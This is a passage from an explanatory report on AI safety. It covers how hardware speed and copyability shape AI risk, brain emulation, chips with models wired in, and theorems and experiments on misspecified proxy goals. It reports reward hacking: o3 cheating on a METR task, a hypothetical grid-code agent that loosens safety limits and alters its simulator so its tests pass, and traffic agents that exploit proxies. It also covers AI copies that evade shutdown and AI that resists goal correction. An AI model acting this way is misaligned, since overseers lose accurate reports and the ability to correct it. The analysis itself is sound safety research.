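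To think a million times faster than a person, the model would have to write 10 million tokens a second. That would take at least 100 billion steps a second, in a computer no more than 1.5 centimetres across. The quantum limit is 10,000 times that speed, so it is no obstacle. Heat is a serious obstacle, and has kept ordinary processors at a few billion cycles a second for about twenty years. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the computer erases 1,000 bits for each multiplication, a cube the size of a large playing die would give off about 3 watts at Landauer's minimum, or more than 30 kilowatts at the efficiency of a 2021 graphics chip.

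Speeds well beyond a million times human speed are harder to reach. If each bit took up 10 cubic nanometres, as in Drexler's estimate for a gate, the same model would fit into a cube 20 micrometres wide. Signals could cross it fast enough for the model to think hundreds of millions of times faster than a person. But even at Landauer's minimum, the cube would produce about 2 kilowatts of heat. Only a reversible computer could avoid this, and it would have to run slowly to save that energy.

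The speedups in sight are much smaller than a million-fold. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports that the two companies aim to offer up to 3,000 tokens a second, about 300 times the speed of human thought. Another tenfold speedup or more looks possible with chips that hold more memory next to their processors. A million-fold speedup would require a new kind of hardware that is fast, dense and efficient at once.

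Mechanical nanocomputers would not be that hardware, because at 100 million cycles a second, the same 10,000 steps per token would limit a model to 10,000 tokens a second, or about 1,000 times human speed. They would increase the number of copies far more than the speed. If an arithmetic unit needs 10,000 locks, and memory and wiring take up 99% of the space, a cubic centimetre could run about 3 million copies of the 100-billion-parameter model, each writing 50 tokens a second.

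## How kinds of hardware differ in ways other than speed

Two AIs could have the same misspecified goal and think at the same speed, yet one could be more dangerous because of its hardware. Hardware affects how easily anyone, including the AI itself, can copy, change or repair the AI. Some writers argue that self-sustaining artificial hardware would eventually kill people whatever the AI's goals were.

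### Digital copies and mortal computers

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) compares two ways to build a computer that learns. A digital computer needs precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but exactly the same program will run on a different machine. An analog computer, which calculates with physical quantities such as the strength of a current, could use very little power and exploit the quirks of its own parts. No other machine would have quite the same quirks, so what the analog computer learned would be useless anywhere else. Hinton calls this *mortal computation* because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024).

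A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by teaching a younger machine to imitate its outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful. Digital copies of a model can share what they learn more quickly. Thousands of copies can each study different data, work out how to change their weights (the adjustable numbers in the network), and then all adopt the average change.

In the interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits when they share what they have learned. A person who reads 5.3 tokens a second takes in at most about 90 bits a second, assuming 100,000 possible tokens. At that rate, a trillion bits would take about 350 years of nonstop reading. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since much of what they exchange is probably redundant,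 but the gap is still enormous.

Hinton adds that the standard procedure for training digital networks scales much better than any known procedure for analog hardware. He concludes that digital AI is probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation. The rapid progress in AI since then has come from digital chips, which doesn't refute that position but gives it little support.

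Exact copying makes a misspecified goal more dangerous in some ways. A fault from training appears in every copy, and if one copy learns to cheat, averaging can spread the behavior to the others. An AI that has copied itself to someone else's machines survives when its owner switches off the original. The hardware overhang also depends on easy copying. The developer in the earlier example could run 120,000 copies the day after training ended, but with mortal computers it would have to teach 120,000 machines.

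Copying also helps people find the fault. They can put one copy through thousands of tests, expect the copies that customers use to behave in much the same way, and go back to an older version if a new one misbehaves. None of this works well with mortal computers. Each machine would need its own tests, and a machine that learned by imitation might pick up a different goal that produced the same outputs during training, like the game-playing agent that learned to run to the end of the level and ignored the coin. A thousand mortal machines might each have a slightly different goal, which would make them less likely to fail all at once but much harder to check.

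The mechanical nanocomputers described earlier are digital, since their parts represent 0 or 1. A program could move between them as easily as between today's chips, so their molecular size would not make them mortal in Hinton's sense.

### Whether an emulated brain would be safer

A human brain is a mortal computer, and emulating it would turn it into a digital program. Some researchers hope that the emulation would keep human values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Eth's suggestion that emulation is likely the best path to safe general AI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral.

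*Superintelligence 27* summarises three reasons Bostrom considers in *Superintelligence* for thinking emulations would be safer than other AI, along with his answers. One reason is that people have a good idea of how human minds perform. Bostrom answers that they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and would have strong reasons to modify one. He also points out that designers can build an AI carefully so that they understand it. Deep learning has weakened this second answer, because most designers have not built AI that way, though they could have.

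Another argument for emulations is that they would inherit human values. Bostrom replies that people are often not very nice, and that preserving someone's values may take a more accurate copy than producing a useful worker does. A company could therefore have a commercially successful emulation that lacked the original person's conscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) mentions aggression and power-seeking among the traits an emulation might inherit. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that even a perfect copy of a decent person may not stay decent, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

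The remaining reason is that takeoff might be slower, perhaps because emulations would be faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer. Bostrom isn't sure it would be slower. A slow takeoff might allow better control, but it would also give several rival groups time to build emulations, which he considers a bad outcome.

Even safe emulations might only postpone the problem, since someone could still build another kind of AI later. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that creating emulations carries a 5% risk. Creating emulations first then reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk from the later AI to below about 16%. It might do so. Bostrom expects the later transition to be less explosive, because emulations would already be fast and numerous, and he thinks a mind is easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability.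 He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

The hope that a brain emulation would inherit human values depends on the part of the brain's workings that scientists understand least. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, separates how a neuron responds to signals from how its connections change over hours and days. Scientists have good equations for the responses, but they know far less about the slower changes, which a person needs in order to learn, because they can't look at the same connection again the next day. The microscopes that show individual connections in enough detail destroy the tissue.

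Some indirect evidence suggests that small errors in the slow changes would matter. Antidepressants alter people's emotional responses, and losing sleep badly impairs memory, yet patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for these changes would probably stay coherent but drift away from the original person, much as someone might after years on a drug. An emulation without these changes might behave plausibly for a few minutes but couldn't form new memories. People who test an emulation with a short conversation could therefore easily miss such faults.

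Nobody is close to emulating a person. Scientists have known the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced simulation can reproduce basic movements but cannot learn. Mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping a mouse's will take another 10 to 15 years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, so faster computers would not help much. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, puts human emulations in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence, if at all.

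*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that developing a whole brain emulation would take at least about a year, even with advanced AI speeding up the work. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on a mouse first, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't go back for information they had missed. An emulation would therefore probably arrive too late to make the first powerful AI safer.

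### What emulation research might produce first

Research that falls short of full brain emulation could still produce something powerful. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicts that crude emulation would yield "a distorted human-ish mind". Before that, he expects the research to lead to *neuromorphic AI*, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying a whole person. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) gives the example of an AI with human patterns of thought but not human motivations, which would be harder to give a safe goal.

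*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all of whole brain emulation would be very good, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad, because AI companies would take the useful parts. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, and it is easier to train a component to be useful than to make it work as the human one does. The resulting emulation might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else.

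*AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a proposal to prefer brain-like AI, on the grounds that people know a lot about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers. That is reasonable if the AI has human drives, but the worry about spillover is that it would have human abilities without those drives.

The spillover probably matters less now than when Bostrom wrote about it in 2014. AI companies have since built powerful and poorly understood systems without waiting for brain research, so the spillover would add to an existing danger. It could still add a lot, because people learn language from far fewer words than language models do, and a company that discovered how might be able to train much more capable AI.

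### Chips with a model built in

An ordinary AI chip reads a model's weights from memory, so it can run different models. Engineers can instead build the weights into the circuit. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) shows why this saves space. A circuit that can multiply any two numbers needs about 250 logic gates. If one of the numbers is always 0.375, the circuit only has to add a quarter of the other number to an eighth of it, which takes 16 gates. A chip built this way also saves the energy of fetching weights from memory.

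Li's chip is a proposal, but the Toronto company Taalas has built a chip of this kind. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's co-founder Bajic, introduces the HC1, which has Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B wired into it and writes 17,000 tokens a second. It cannot run any other model (heise online, *AI inference cast in silicon*). Bajic says it takes two months to put a new model into a chip after receiving it, and planned to put a frontier model on the company's next design by winter. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would add the technology to its own AI products. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) calls the HC1 a test chip, so the technology is still at an early stage.

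Large models are harder to build into a chip. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) calculates that a simple design for a 120-billion-parameter model would cover 176,000 square millimetres and need more than 200 sets of the masks that manufacturers use to print circuits. Developers also update their models about once a year, which would make the masks obsolete. The paper proposes storing the weights in the pattern of metal wires, which would require far fewer masks. Wright, Wang and colleagues, in *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), think that yearly updates make fixed chips more attractive, because a manufacturer could release a new chip with each generation of models.

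A model wired into a chip can't rewrite its own weights, whether or not it is trustworthy. This blocks one route to rapid self-improvement, but the AI could still keep notes, write software or train a different model on ordinary chips. Fixed weights would not stop reward hacking either. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's programming task while its weights were fixed, as they normally are when people use a language model.

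It would also be harder to steal a model from a fixed chip. Li estimates that extracting one would take more than $50,000 of specialised equipment, compared with $2,000 when the weights are stored as software. This might slow an AI trying to copy itself, though the developer would presumably keep the original file on an ordinary computer, where it would be no harder to copy than before.

But the makers can't rewrite the weights either. *AI baked into silicon*, a blog post about Taalas, says that if the model has a flaw, the manufacturer can't push an update. The manufacturer may also have no record of how people use the chip and no way to cut them off. To replace the model, it would have to make new chips, which takes at least two months by Bajic's figure, and then persuade everyone to swap them. The post therefore recommends testing a model's safety thoroughly before putting it into millions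 of chips. Testers would need to examine the version that goes into the chip, because Taalas rounds the weights so coarsely that the model loses some quality.

The tree-chopping experiment described earlier shows that the harm an agent does can depend on when its weights stop changing. Fixing the weights while the agent was still clumsy would have saved the trees, but fixing them once it was skilled and before it learned to chop sparingly would have made the damage permanent.

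Designers can compromise by leaving a small part of the model changeable. The HC1 has memory for *adapters*, small sets of extra numbers that adjust how the model behaves. The manufacturer could use an adapter to correct some faults, but *AI baked into silicon* warns that an attacker could use the same memory to remove safeguards. An AI with access to that memory could presumably do the same. In Li's design, the record of the conversation stays on an ordinary host computer, so people could monitor the AI there or disconnect it.

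Fixed chips would also limit the number of copies of an AI, because each additional copy needs its own chip. If a developer trains a new and more dangerous AI, the existing fixed chips can't run it. Fixed chips would therefore contribute very little directly to a hardware overhang. They might contribute indirectly, since every customer who moves to a fixed chip frees an ordinary one for training new models.

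Wright and colleagues want to go beyond wiring and use a material itself to calculate. In one of their examples, light passes through a block of glass and comes out as the answer, with each tiny variation in the glass's structure representing a parameter. If each parameter took up a cubic micrometre, a model with 10¹⁵ parameters, about a thousand times as many as today's largest, would fit in a cube 10 centimetres wide, though training a model that large may not be feasible. The finished block might also differ from the trained model, and Wright and colleagues suggest that a programmable part could compensate. Two blocks of the same design might then behave slightly differently, so they would be harder to test than digital copies.

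### Whether artificial hardware is dangerous in itself

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that even an AI with good goals would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Remmelt Ellen has explained Landry's reasoning to AI safety researchers under the name *substrate-needs convergence*. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen describes it as a form of natural selection among the machine's own parts, which, unlike instrumental convergence, doesn't require the AI to plan anything.

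The argument starts with an AI that can maintain and replace all its own hardware. Its parts wear out, and their replacements vary a little. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that make those variants more common. The AI's control system cannot detect and correct all these effects. Machines need different conditions from people, so the effects that accumulate suit machines and are toxic to living things. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary for general readers, concludes that any use of artificial general intelligence will eventually end all carbon-based life.

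*Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to "fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems". No present AI is close to self-sufficient, because people run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. An AI with a misspecified goal could do its damage long before machines took over all that work. Molecular nanotechnology could bring self-sufficiency nearer, because machines that build copies of themselves would need far fewer suppliers than a chip factory does.

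Selection also needs variation that passes from one generation to the next, and digital copying can remove nearly all accidental variation. If a computer attaches a 256-bit check number to a program, a random copying error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed. But an AI that learns constantly changes its software, and new hardware and a changing environment introduce differences that a check number would not detect. One reader objected that selection cannot act on a single AI with no competitors. Another answered that anything complex enough to be generally intelligent probably has parts that act semi-independently.

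The step about control is the weakest. Ellen argues that no method can constrain most of the effects that an AI's parts have on the environment. That may well be true, but people can survive without control over most effects if they have breathable air, tolerable temperatures, clean water and food. An AI whose goal was human survival could measure those few conditions and shut down whatever was spoiling them, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the molecules in it.

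Landry and Ellen can reply that this control would have to work forever. If it has a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and is certain to fail eventually. But if the controllers learn from experience and the yearly risk halves every century, the chance that the control never fails is about 82%. To show that disaster is inevitable, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the risk cannot keep falling, and the difficulty of predicting every effect of a machine doesn't show that.

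Machines' different needs also don't imply that they would make the Earth lethal. A critic of Ellen's essay *The control problem* observed that machines have the rest of the solar system to work with, and called the argument a plausible scenario rather than a proof. Ellen replied that this confuses planning with selection, because even if some machines left, others would stay, and a few decades of their growth could be enough to end human civilisation. This is a fair answer to the idea that machines would go elsewhere, but it assumes that nobody could limit the ones that stayed. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped check for accuracy, takes no side, although its author became less sceptical while writing it.

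The more common view is that an AI's goals decide the outcome and its materials matter only indirectly. Hinton thinks people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, so he thinks the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. This view fits digital computers well, because a program that gives the same outputs on two different chips is pursuing the same goal on both.

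An AI pursuing its goals could also act faster than selection among its parts, which works over many generations of hardware. If the AI checked its own factories, it could notice a harmful change and reverse it within days. But an AI that was good at preventing drift would protect whatever goal it already had, including a misspecified one.

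## What has been proved about misspecified goals and growing capability

A misspecified goal might do little harm while an AI is weak, but a great deal once the AI is good at pursuing it. Researchers have proved that this happens in some simple mathematical models.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains one of the earlier results. In its model, people always want more of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot raises its score as far as it can on a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If the world ever settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the world would not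 have settled yet.

An attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, each attribute must bring less and less benefit per unit of resources as it increases, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far.

Their example is a system that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising income, how worthwhile people find what they watch, variety, and the health of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose income and worthwhile viewing start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. Optimizing a proxy that counts only income and worthwhile viewing raises the total at first, because those two started low. The total peaks at 20, when all four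 are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the total ends at about 14.1, with variety and community health both at zero.

One concern in NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was whether the result applied to real-world settings. Neth later objected that the model covers only proxies that omit something people value. A proxy could include everything people value and still be too simple.

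Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and prove that such proxies can fail too. Their online summary, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its goal includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but weights them differently than the owners do. With the wrong weights, the plan that scores highest is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

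Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth 0 because it makes two trains collide. A proxy could agree with people about the first three but rate the collision 1.0, and an AI that optimised that proxy would crash the trains. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so such a proxy could pass a test that tolerated even one error in a million.

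A stronger test would exclude this. If the proxy were never off by more than 0.05 in any setting, the setting it ranked highest would be within 0.1 of the best one. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* says it is doubtful that anyone could check this guarantee everywhere, since one overlooked setting is enough to break it. According to the summary, the theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

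### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a stronger result. Under the paper's conditions, any proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the proxy contains a certain amount of information about what people want.

In the model, a designer gives an agent a proxy. The agent knows how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The environment then produces an outcome, which is a whole course of events, such as everything that happens in a company's software from now on. The designer assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent's goal is *consequentialist*, meaning it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent got there. Training an AI to imitate people's actions would give it a different kind of objective, which the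 theorem doesn't cover.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of two reference outcomes. In the first, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal does everything in its power to achieve it, and might rearrange the world into something of no use to anyone. A catastrophic outcome is therefore worse than the untrained robot's, but it need not be anything like human extinction.

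One example is an AI that writes code for an electricity grid. It scores well if there are few outages and its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent AI would be much safer, because its changes would never get into the codebase.

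The same researchers have since had doubts about using an arbitrary goal as a reference point, because it is not obvious what an agent with such a goal would achieve. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* instead compares the world as it would go without the AI with a course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. In the game Minecraft, for instance, the world without the AI may contain a city that a player spent months building, while nearly every random arrangement of blocks is rubble. In a simpler grid-based example, the world without the AI is worth 7.8 and an unrelated course of events is worth 0, so an AI that achieved 3.9 would have undone half of what people had gained.

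The 2026 theorem uses the older definition. Let *v* be the threshold. Let *b* be the baseline term, which is the average value that comes of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let *a* be attainability, the chance that an agent that knew its environment and aimed at one particular outcome would get it. This chance is an average over all the environments the designer thinks possible, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy has to contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

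(1 ÷ *a*) × [*v* log₂(*v* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*) ÷ (1 − *b*))]

The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to point the agent to a safe outcome once. The factor 1 ÷ *a* is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible. The next safe outcome may be impossible too, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives to steer the agent to.

### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and one in a thousand is safe. Someone sorts the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer must write the proxy before anyone knows which group that is.

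The agent will find out which group is attainable and choose whatever the proxy ranks highest in it. For the agent to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. Picking out a safe outcome when only one in a thousand is safe takes about 10 bits. Doing so in half of the groups takes an average of 5 bits per group, less 1 bit because it doesn't matter which half the designer gets right, which leaves 4 bits per group. Knowing what is safe in one group doesn't help with the others, so a million groups take about 4 million bits.

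Marklund and colleagues assume that in this toy world, a policy chosen at random is more likely to be safe than an outcome chosen at random. The untrained robot, for example, lies harmlessly on the floor, even though most possible arrangements of the room would be bad. A capable agent is more dangerous because it chooses among outcomes.

### Half a megabyte or a million terabytes

The full formula gives the same answer. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, the part in brackets comes to 3.98, and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the length of a novel. If people supplied the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would give at most one bit. At ten seconds a choice, a hundred people could make 4 million choices in under three weeks, at a cost that would be negligible for an AI company.

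The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when the numbers are much more extreme, and attainability matters far more than the baseline term.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | one in a thousand | 500 bytes |
| 0.001 | one in a million | half a megabyte |
| one in a trillion | one in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.001 | one in a trillion | half a terabyte |

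Marklund and colleagues think the proxy would need an extreme amount of information in practice. An outcome for their coding agent includes every future request, every piece of incoming data and every test log, so describing a single one might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Supplying a million terabytes would take more than 300 years, even if all eight billion people on Earth chose between a pair of outcomes every ten seconds, day and night.

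It takes terabytes to describe one exact outcome, but the proxy only has to lead the agent to some safe outcome, which can take far less information. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, 10 bits are enough, however long the full description is. For the part in brackets to reach a terabyte, the baseline term would need almost five trillion zeros after the decimal point. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all conceivable ones, since almost every possible terabyte of data is noise. But noise is obviously worthless, so a designer could exclude it with a short rule, such as that the records should look like those of a working grid.

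The theorem does not allow for such rules. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other, even one that differs only in a single temperature reading. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and the values of different clusters are independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance of reaching a cluster.

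They argue that clusters are unlikely to help much because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so if one outcome in a cluster is impossible, the others probably are too. That may be true when an outcome is impossible for an important reason, such as too few power stations on the grid, but it fails when the reason is trivial. Grid records include thousands of weather readings that nobody controls, so an agent has almost no chance of producing any exact set of records. But if people don't care about small differences in the weather, all the records that differ only in that way belong in one cluster, which the agent may be able to reach almost every time. With an attainability near one, the bound drops from millions of bits to about four.

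The size of the bound depends on how many situations differ in ways that people care about, and on how far a judgement about one situation carries over to others. Present AI models carry judgements over fairly well; otherwise nobody could train them on a limited number of examples. But they sometimes carry over the wrong thing, as the game-playing agent that ignored the coin did. Nobody has measured either factor for a real AI system, and until someone does, the theorem cannot show that writing a safe goal is impractical.

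### Why a little optimisation can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can supply, some combination of proxy and amount of optimisation pressure lets an agent do better than one that knows nothing.

In the proof, an agent starts with a set of policies that look equally good in advance and chooses among them at random. Optimisation pressure, written λ, shifts its choices towards policies with higher proxy scores, making each policy's probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). The proxy score combines a weak signal of people's true values with much larger random errors. The errors raise the scores of bad policies as often as those of good ones, so the first small increase in pressure makes good policies more likely on average. The only other condition is that the policies sometimes differ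 in true value.

A made-up example shows how the benefit can turn into harm. Suppose an agent has 1,000 policies. Of these, 499 are worth 0.6 each and 500 are worth 0.4 each, and the proxy scores them all correctly. The last is a disaster worth −1, but the proxy gives it a perfect score of 1.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
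| 5 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.94 | −0.77 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, so a designer who looked only at that score would see nothing wrong. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a useful amount of pressure exists for some proxy, but the designer can't use it to work out where to stop.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a family of methods that adjust how strongly a system favours high proxy scores. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, as this strength increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. If the true reward rises at first and then starts to fall, favouring high proxy scores even more strongly will therefore keep lowering it.

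The harm from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that strong optimisation becomes useless, and beyond a certain point harmful, as large errors become more common relative to the variation in true value. If a proxy for essay quality is never off by more than one mark in a hundred, the highest-scoring essay is still a good one. But if it overrates one essay in a million by a thousand marks, a search through many millions will select one of the overrated ones.

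Developers already limit optimisation pressure by keeping a model's behaviour close to what it was before reinforcement learning or by stopping the training early. Cross and colleagues recommend considering Jessica Taylor's proposal of *quantilizers*, AIs that pick at random from, say, the top tenth of their options. In the example above, a quantilizer would choose the disastrous policy only once in a hundred times and achieve an average value of 0.58, better than anything in the table. But all these methods hold an AI close to ordinary behaviour, which makes it less likely to do extraordinary things that people want, such as curing cancer.

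### Where faster hardware comes in

Time is not a variable in Marklund and colleagues' theorems. An agent that takes a century to find the policy with the highest proxy score ends up with the same policy as one that takes a second. Speed matters only if it leads to more optimisation or leaves people less time to step in.

Faster computers could increase optimisation by letting an AI examine more options. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies, an AI could examine some at random and use the one with the highest proxy score. If it has time to examine only ten, it will probably find a good policy and miss the disastrous one, and the policy it chooses will have an average value of about 0.58. If it examines 100, the average falls to 0.44. On a computer a hundred times faster than the one that manages ten, it could examine all 1,000 in the same time, and it would choose the disastrous policy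 every time. If a developer limited the faster computer to ten policies, it would do no more harm than the slower one.

Neither theorem establishes how much extra computing power would be dangerous. The information bound concerns an agent that optimises perfectly and Goldilocks' Law one that barely optimises, while real AI is somewhere in between. A thousandfold increase in computing power might push a system past the point where more optimisation starts to do harm, or it might fall far short. Only experiments on trained models can help locate that point.

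Many present systems also differ from the agent in the theorems in that they run with fixed weights and don't explicitly search for the policy with the highest score, although they may behave as if they did. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when these systems are safe to future work. Running one on a faster chip adds no optimisation pressure from training, but it does let the model evaluate more plans before it acts.

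Hardware that gave an AI greater power over the physical world could shrink the information bound. If molecular machines let an AI bring about almost any outcome it chose, attainability would be close to one, and the bound would fall to a few bits. The designer would need to describe only one safe outcome. That doesn't make such an AI safe, because a small bound means only that the theorem no longer rules out a simple goal. With so small a bound, the theorem also doesn't support the claim that nanotechnology makes goals harder to specify.

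One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results does involve time. They let people replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes they most want more of. The robot then makes things better at every step if it wastes no resources and does not change the world too much between corrections. How much it changes the world depends on its speed multiplied by the interval, so a robot that works a thousand times faster needs correcting a thousand times as often.

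In the video example, suppose the system raises income and worthwhile viewing by one point a month. People have three months to change the proxy before total value starts to fall, and nearly five before it drops below its starting level. If everything happened a thousand times faster, those times would shrink to a little over two hours and about three and a half hours. A real recommendation system could not speed up that much, because it works by influencing viewers, who would still need the same time to watch a video. An AI that managed other software would not have this limit.

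### Asking people as the AI goes along

Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI should keep learning what people want while it works. People could comment on what it does, and the AI could ask them about outcomes it was unsure of. It could also learn from its surroundings, since people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

The toy case shows why this could make such a difference. The designer needed 4 million bits only because the proxy had to cover a million groups of outcomes before anyone knew which group would be attainable. If the agent first finds out which group is attainable and then asks people about that group alone, about ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify a safe outcome. The information bound therefore applies to goals that people fix in advance, and it is a strong reason not to fix them in advance.

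For this to work, people have to answer the AI's questions before it acts. Answering ten questions at ten seconds each takes 100 seconds. In that time, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could do about 28 hours of human thinking, and one that thinks a million times faster could do more than three years' worth. Waiting would waste most of the speed advantage that the AI's owners had paid for, so they might be tempted to let it act without asking. Human reaction times also matter, especially when the AI is dealing with something that changes by the second.

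Owners could train another model to predict what people would say and let it answer at machine speed. But its predictions would be another proxy, and an AI that searched through enough plans could find ones the model misjudged. People can also give wrong answers, and an AI can learn to persuade them instead of doing what they want, as in the human feedback experiment described earlier.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the AI must not interfere with people's ability to change its goal. Their model assumes that it won't, but the argument from instrumental convergence gives some reason to doubt this.

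The AI could instead be made to wait for an answer only before it takes an irreversible action. It could then do everything else at full speed, and people would have far fewer questions to answer. The designer would still have to write a rule in advance for recognising which actions are irreversible.

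## Experiments on misspecified goals as models get stronger

Experimenters have given AI systems a faulty goal and then made the systems stronger to see how the goal's effect changes. Two studies from 2022 used systems that are tiny by present standards, but unlike in most later work, the experimenters could measure the true objective as well as the proxy.

### Larger agents with faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to Covid, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road. For each reward, they trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters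 as the smallest.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a particular size. Pan and colleagues call this sudden drop a *phase transition*.

One of the sudden falls happened where cars merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks steered their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. The far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp never finished their journeys. Testing only the smaller networks would have given no warning of this.

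Counting five failures overstates the harm, however. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which raised the total bill even after allowing for hospital visits. Many patients would accept that. In the Covid simulation, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average by imposing restrictions early. This counts as a failure because the true reward included political cost, and early restrictions are unpopular. The other three failures are the clearest, and all come from the traffic simulation.

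Pan and colleagues also varied training time. On one of the Riverraid rewards, longer training raised the true score at first and then lowered it. In a test closer to the question of hardware, they varied how finely the traffic agent could set its acceleration, reasoning that better technology might let a car correct its course every millisecond instead of every second. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. But the test changed only how precisely the agent could act and didn't change how often it acted.

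The researchers then tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. Every detector did poorly on at least one task. On that task, given one bad agent and one acceptable agent, it would have identified the bad one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Measuring the rise and the fall

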